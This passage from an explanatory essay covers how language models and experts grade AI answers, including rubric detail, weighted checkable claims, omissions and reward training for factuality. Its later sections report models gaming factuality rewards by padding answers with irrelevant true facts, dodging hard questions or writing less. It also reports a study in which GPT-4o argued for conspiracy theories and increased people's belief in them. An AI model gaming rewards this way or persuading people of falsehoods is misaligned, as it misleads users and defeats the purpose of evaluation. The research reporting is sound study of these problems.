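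By contrast, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, didn't use a rubric for its main results. Experts compared unlabelled work by people and AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. They often considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and comparing the work directly let them do so without first listing everything that mattered.

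### How closely do graders match experts?

Models often agree well with people on single rubric items. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 judgements about AI-written reports. The models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.4% of the time. On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items, slightly more than the 81.1% for two analysts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model matched human verdicts on 89.3% of 664 items, although two of the paper's authors gave those verdicts.

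Agreement is lower for broader judgements. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the experts' judgements of which of two pieces of work was better. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. The model also did worse on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model and models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI still recommends having human experts judge the work.

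The choice of grader can matter more than the rubric. Haque and colleagues gave experts and three models the same guidance for grading investment reports on coherence, depth and other qualities that the study calls largely subjective. When the researchers compared grades across pairs of reports, GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 80% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%. The test covered only eight companies, but a mechanical check would not produce such differences, because it gives the same result on any computer.

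*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement between people as the practical ceiling for an automated grader on subjective rubrics. This is a sensible benchmark, but a grader can exceed it. If two people each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items, they agree with each other 82% of the time, while a perfect grader agrees with each of them 90% of the time. This may be why the models in *FinResearchBench II* agreed with analysts more often than the analysts agreed with one another. When people disagree because they value different things, however, there is no correct verdict for a grader to find.

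### What happened when DEER added more detail

If narrower questions are easier to decide, graders should agree more as a rubric becomes more detailed. Han and colleagues tested this with DEER, their benchmark for research reports. Five models graded 45 reports in four ways, each adding something to the one before:

1. They gave each report a single overall score.
2. They scored five dimensions, such as analytical soundness and structure.
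3. They scored 101 detailed items within those dimensions.
4. They also received guidance that an expert had written for the particular task.

Two experts in the subject rated each report independently, taking 1.5 hours on average. The second column below uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The last column is the share of report pairs that the models and experts ranked the same way.

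| Method | Agreement among the five models | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.46 | 0.63 | 68% |
| Five dimensions | 0.32 | 0.66 | 77% |
| 101 items | 0.33 | 0.64 | 76% |
| 101 items and expert guidance | 0.55 | 0.73 | 84% |
| *Two experts with each other* | | *0.81* | *79%* |

Agreement among the models fell from 0.46 with the first method to 0.33 with the third. Nearly all of the drop came with the five dimensions, and very little with the 101 items. But the items made the models' rankings of the reports less similar, and a separate measure of that similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

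When the models scored reports on five dimensions instead of giving only an overall score, they agreed less with one another but ranked more pairs as the experts did. Perhaps the models had based their overall scores on similar first impressions, and the dimensions made them consider more of the report.

The guidance made the largest difference. For a report on value iteration, a method for planning a series of decisions, it listed 12 requirements. One was to derive a particular bound on how fast the method converges. Another was to show a case in which rounding errors or poor scaling make the method stop too early or seem slow. A model without the guidance might not notice that either was missing. The instructions also gave the guidance priority over everything else, so it's unsurprising that the models agreed more.

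The detailed items were still useful. When Han and colleagues kept the guidance but removed the items, the correlation with experts fell from 0.73 to 0.63, about the same as for a single overall score. Keeping the items but removing the guidance gave 0.64. Apparently the models needed both an expert's knowledge of the task and a list that made them apply it throughout the report.

These numbers are less precise than they look, because the researchers calculated each correlation from only three reports on the same task, then averaged the results over 15 tasks. The comparison in the last row also favours the models, because it compares them with the average of two experts but compares each expert with a single colleague, whose rating is less steady.

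### Consensus among models is not enough

DEER improved agreement with experts by adding expert knowledge. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve rubrics without human labels. They had five models apply rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and general chat. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the items on which the models disagreed most.

Rewriting the disputed items raised agreement among the models on news summaries from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. Rewriting other items instead produced little of this increase, so the choice of items affected how much the models agreed. On the other two collections, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets the researchers had set in advance. Simply splitting the original rubrics into lists slightly lowered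 agreement among the models on the summaries and the medical conversations.

The study also reports less favourable results for HealthBench grading than OpenAI's comparison with doctors did. With the official grading instructions, the five models' majority verdict scored 0.62 out of 1 against the physicians' majority verdict, on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The original rubric wording did better by 0.06. However, the models ran at or near their lowest reasoning settings, and physicians also disagree with each other on many of these criteria.

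*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between consensus and human opinion. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

| What they rated | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
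| Whether the answer met verifiable requirements of the task | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the rubric with verifiable requirements, models' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between two people. On the other two, which the study classes as subjective, it was 58% and 66%, even though the models agreed with one another about as much as people did. Averaging more models didn't close the gap, because the models shared the same tendencies. A literature review in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) similarly reports that models match human scores well on structured tasks with explicit criteria, but that researchers know much less about how reliable they are on other tasks.

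The people didn't agree closely with each other either. The correlations between them were about 0.36 on the subjective rubrics, so a model that matched their average perfectly would still disagree with many of them.

### What becomes mechanical and what moves

Once a grader has decided every item in a rubric, a program can calculate the score. A program can also decide items about length, format or the presence of particular words. The rest of the judgement stays with the grader, who decides the other items, or shifts to the people who choose, word and weight the items.

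Han and Kim tested how many rubric items a program could check. They split their rubrics into 75 items and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to match each one to a suitable program, but it found no matches. The model could choose from only four programs, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and words shared with the source. More programs might have matched a few items, so the result doesn't prove that all 75 need judgement. It shows that splitting a rubric into small items isn't always enough to let a program check them.

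One item in DEER requires an introduction to include the report's topic, problem and significance, and another requires it to be "sufficiently developed for a professional report". A reader can decide the first fairly easily, but the second still requires a broad judgement, though about a smaller piece of text. Graders also have to score each item from 1 to 10, where 9 or 10 for quality means the level of a top international journal and 5 or 6 can mean a well-written master's thesis.

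Even a simple average involves decisions about weight. DEER averages coverage items and quality items separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. Its criterion for introductions has one coverage item and three quality items, so the coverage item counts three times as much as each quality item, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Researchers also disagree about the choice of scale. Haque and colleagues used four grades, from poor to excellent, because they expected people and models to apply them more consistently than a 10-point scale. In DEER's tests, a 10-point scale matched experts better than a 5-point one, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.69.

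Selecting items for consistency can change what a rubric measures. *FinResearchBench II* uses unanimity among three models to decide which items to keep. In its test, the models disagreed on 616 of the 4,052 judgements, and the analysts disagreed on 60% of those and 17% of the rest. Removing such items makes the grading more reliable, but it may also remove the difficult questions that distinguish a good report from an adequate one.

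Supporters of rubrics can reply that moving a judgement into a rubric is often worthwhile. Experts can write down their standards once, before they see any answers, and other people can inspect and criticise those standards. DEER's experts wrote guidance for 50 tasks, which a model then applied to 800 reports. Rating all the reports would have taken one expert 1,200 hours, at 1.5 hours per report, while automated grading cost about $0.50 to $1 per report. For a supervisor who can't read everything, a consistent grader that usually agrees with experts may be far better than no grader, even if none of its grading is mechanical.

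That advantage depends on reusing the same standards many times. The bakery owner's question may never come up again in the same form, and a rubric for it would have to reflect her finances, her customers and her willingness to take risks. A model could write one on the spot, but choosing the items would be another judgement by a model. Medical rubrics avoid some of this difficulty because doctors share many standards for a safe reply that apply to any patient.

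No comparable group of experts can settle moral and political claims. A rubric can instead test whether an answer is balanced. One of DEER's items requires a report to include several stakeholders' perspectives "where essential". A grader could confirm that the reply to the bakery owner mentions pedestrians, drivers and shopkeepers, but someone must first decide whether the list should include people on the side streets, who would get the diverted traffic.

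## Does the checkable part include the claims that matter most?

A simple count of checkable claims gives a meter reading the same weight as the recommendation based on it. People who ask for advice usually care most about the recommendation, which depends on judgements that can't be checked against any record. Most of the claims in an answer can therefore be checkable even when the main one is not. If the user asks for a fact instead, the most important claim may be the easiest to check.

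### Weighting the claims

A weighted share takes importance into account:

weighted share = sum of (w × c) ÷ sum of w

Here w is a claim's importance to the reader's decision, and c is 1 if the claim has a mechanical check and 0 if it doesn't. If w is the same for every claim, the result is the share of claims that have a mechanical check.

Suppose the reader of the answer about electricity suppliers gives half of the total weight to the recommendation.

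| | Claim | c | w | w × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current rate is fixed until 31 March | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The rival charges 25 cents per kWh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The household used 3,000 kWh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Switching saves $90 a year | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Most people who switch are glad they did | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | The exit fee is relatively cheap | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Market prices will fall in the spring | 0 | 2 | 0 |
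| 8 | The household should switch now | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **4** | **20** | **5** |

The plain share is 50% and the weighted share is 25%. The gap would be much wider if the assistant added 12 checkable details from the contract, such as the customer number and the billing address. The plain share would rise to 16 in 20, or 80%, but the weighted share would rise only to 6.2 ÷ 21.2, or 29%, if each detail had a weight of 0.1. The recommendation carries half of the original weight, so as long as it has no check, the weighted share of the original eight claims cannot exceed 50%, even if the other seven can all be checked.

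The weights depend on the reader. Someone who has already decided to switch for any saving above $50 a year cares mostly about claim 4. Swapping the weights of claims 4 and 8 gives a weighted share of 65%, higher than the plain share. Choosing the weights is therefore a judgement. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, leave open where the weights should come from. They expect that weights would have to reflect users' preferences and might vary with the type of question.

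### When the key fact is wrong or missing

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues also tested how much an important error affects a score that counts all claims equally. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then made two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with a false version of it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, one version left out the sentence naming the Apache, and the other named the Sioux instead. The table covers the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer.

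| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims with support | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital facts from the sources that the answer included | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-4o labelled only about 4 of the 22 claims in a typical original answer as vital, so one false claim barely changed the overall score. Counting only the vital claims made the false version stand out, but not the version with the missing fact, because the omission added no false claims. Only the last measure detected the omission. GPT-4o also wrote, altered and judged the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a lookup could settle many of the vital claims here, including the one about Geronimo's tribe.

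### What an answer leaves out

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the electricity contract lets the household leave without a fee after 31 March. The assistant could quote the fixed rate accurately without mentioning this, and the user might pay a fee that she could have avoided by waiting. Checking the eight claims wouldn't reveal the omission. Detecting it requires a list of what the answer should include, just as detecting missing entries in an agent's log requires a list of what should be there.

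Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a list automatically and weight it by importance. For each question, their system retrieves documents, and a language model extracts short facts from them. After the system merges near-duplicates, a model rates each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and on salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings together give the fact's importance. A model judge then decides which facts the answer states or clearly implies:

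weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all the facts

This has the same form as the weighted share, with "covered" in place of "checkable".

When every listed fact counted equally, the six small or older models tested covered 3% to 11% of the facts in biographies, 30% to 44% in answers to questions from a collection called LongFact, and 4% to 9% in a more varied set. They covered the few most important facts better than the full list. When the list contained only one fact, they often did better with the most salient fact than with the most relevant one. A model may therefore easily leave out a fact that matters to one user's question but isn't prominent, such as the date when an exit fee ends.

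The absolute figures are less reliable. The evidence supported only 8% of one Llama model's biographical claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports 26% for the same model, tested using web search. The documents behind the lists may have lacked many relevant facts. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision, the share of their claims that the evidence supports, than on recall. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

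In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) used fixed rules to extract from Formula 1 timing data a complete list of the facts that a good explanation of a racing decision should cover, such as the laps on which a driver stopped and the tyres fitted. A language model picked out the claims in each explanation, and a program compared them with the data. In English, the data supported 82% to 90% of the claims by six leading models, but the models covered only 42% to 84% of the facts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 86% and 53%.

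Telling five models to include every fact didn't raise their average recall, which fell from 60% to 47%. Only two models improved. The effect on rankings depended on the language. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but came last on a score that combines precision and recall, while in English it came first on the combined score.

No such list exists for the electricity answer. Someone would first have to decide which of the household's circumstances matter.

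### When the premises are true and the conclusion doesn't follow

The electricity answer predicts that prices will fall in the spring, then recommends switching now. If the rival's tariff would lock the household in for a year, the forecast is a reason to wait. The recommendation could therefore be poor even if every premise were true. Lookups check only the premises, whereas a proof check covers each step from the premises to the conclusion. If the user supplied a rule, such as switching whenever the first year's saving exceeds the exit fee, a calculation could show whether the recommendation follows from it, though she would still have to decide whether the rule suited her.

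True statements can also imply a false story. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split them into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup, but the altered version places it after his former partner's outing with someone else, so that it seems to be a reaction to the outing.

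They then measured how often an evaluator scored the accurate text higher than the altered one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which checks each small claim separately, did so 50.5% of the time. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini judging the whole text, reached 64.2%. The altered texts give a false order of events, but the order, like other connections between facts, is lost when the text is split into separate claims. Newer models may be better at judging whole texts, but a method that ignores the order can't detect this kind of error.

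Mostly true claims can also persuade people of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. A separate AI system rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Belief in the theories rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may explain some of that increase, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive true claims alone would be.

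### What happens when systems earn rewards for supported claims

An assistant could make its electricity answer fully checkable by deleting claims 5 to 8, but the user would get no recommendation. Training with reinforcement learning can encourage similar behaviour because it makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. If the score is the share of claims with support, a model can raise its score by adding easy facts, avoiding hard questions or writing less.

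A measure called F1@K tries to discourage very short answers. Song and colleagues adopted it from SAFE for VeriScore:

precision P = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall R = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to the same kind of question. The choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented answers show:

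| Answer | F1@K if K is 5 | F1@K if K is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with 5 of 5 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Long, with 12 of 20 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Padding can still raise an F1@K score. If K is 20 and 16 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding 20 true but irrelevant facts raises the score from 0.80 to 0.95.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this kind of padding when they trained a Llama model. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version answered that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table compares the original model with three versions trained with different rewards. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the answer to the original model's.

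| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest precision and the most supported claims was the least popular, because it included true statements that were less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this and reduced precision only slightly, but it relied on a model's judgement of what was relevant.

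*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward, which a model received only if a second model found no conflict between its answer and the retrieved documents. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average number of incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to decline more than half of a set of short factual questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Because an answer that makes no claims can receive the full reward, training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When that penalty was too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

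Shorter answers can also lose correct facts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the main reward only when every claim in a long answer had support. On LongFact, the precision of a smaller Qwen model rose from 90% to 97%, but its claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, which works out to a drop from about 20 supported claims to 14. The researchers tried three ways to encourage detail. Answers stayed short when they penalized thin answers, and also when they rewarded answers that a model judge found more informative than the original model's. Rewarding the number of claims made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy.

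These rewards look less effective when measured by F1@K. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 out of 100 on five sets of questions before this training. It scored 65.2 after training with a VeriScore reward, 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward, and 30.2 after being taught to decline when unsure. The two rewards did help a Llama model, raising its score from 61.5 to about 68. The paper's own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps, which raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6.

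*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model both for being truthful and for covering a prepared checklist of facts. This should discourage omissions if the checklist contains the facts that matter.

### What checking the premises can achieve

Factual checks can be important even when their weighted share is low. The meter reading has a weight of only 1 in the table, but an error in it could reverse the recommendation. Weighting each claim separately can easily miss this, because a premise's importance depends partly on the conclusions that rest on it.

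Factual corrections can also change people's minds. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. Costello and colleagues also told participants that the AI had misled them, which may explain part of the drop. Whether a conspiracy happened is a factual question, so corrections may have less effect when people disagree about values.

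Even then, a check can show people what they disagree about. Suppose two people in the household argue about switching, and the exit fee is $50. One thinks they use 3,000 kWh a year, and the other thinks they use 1,000. If the meter records show 1,000 kWh, switching saves only $30 a year, and both may decide to stay. If the records show 3,000 kWh, they would be $40 better off in the first year after switching, and they can argue about whether that is worth the trouble.
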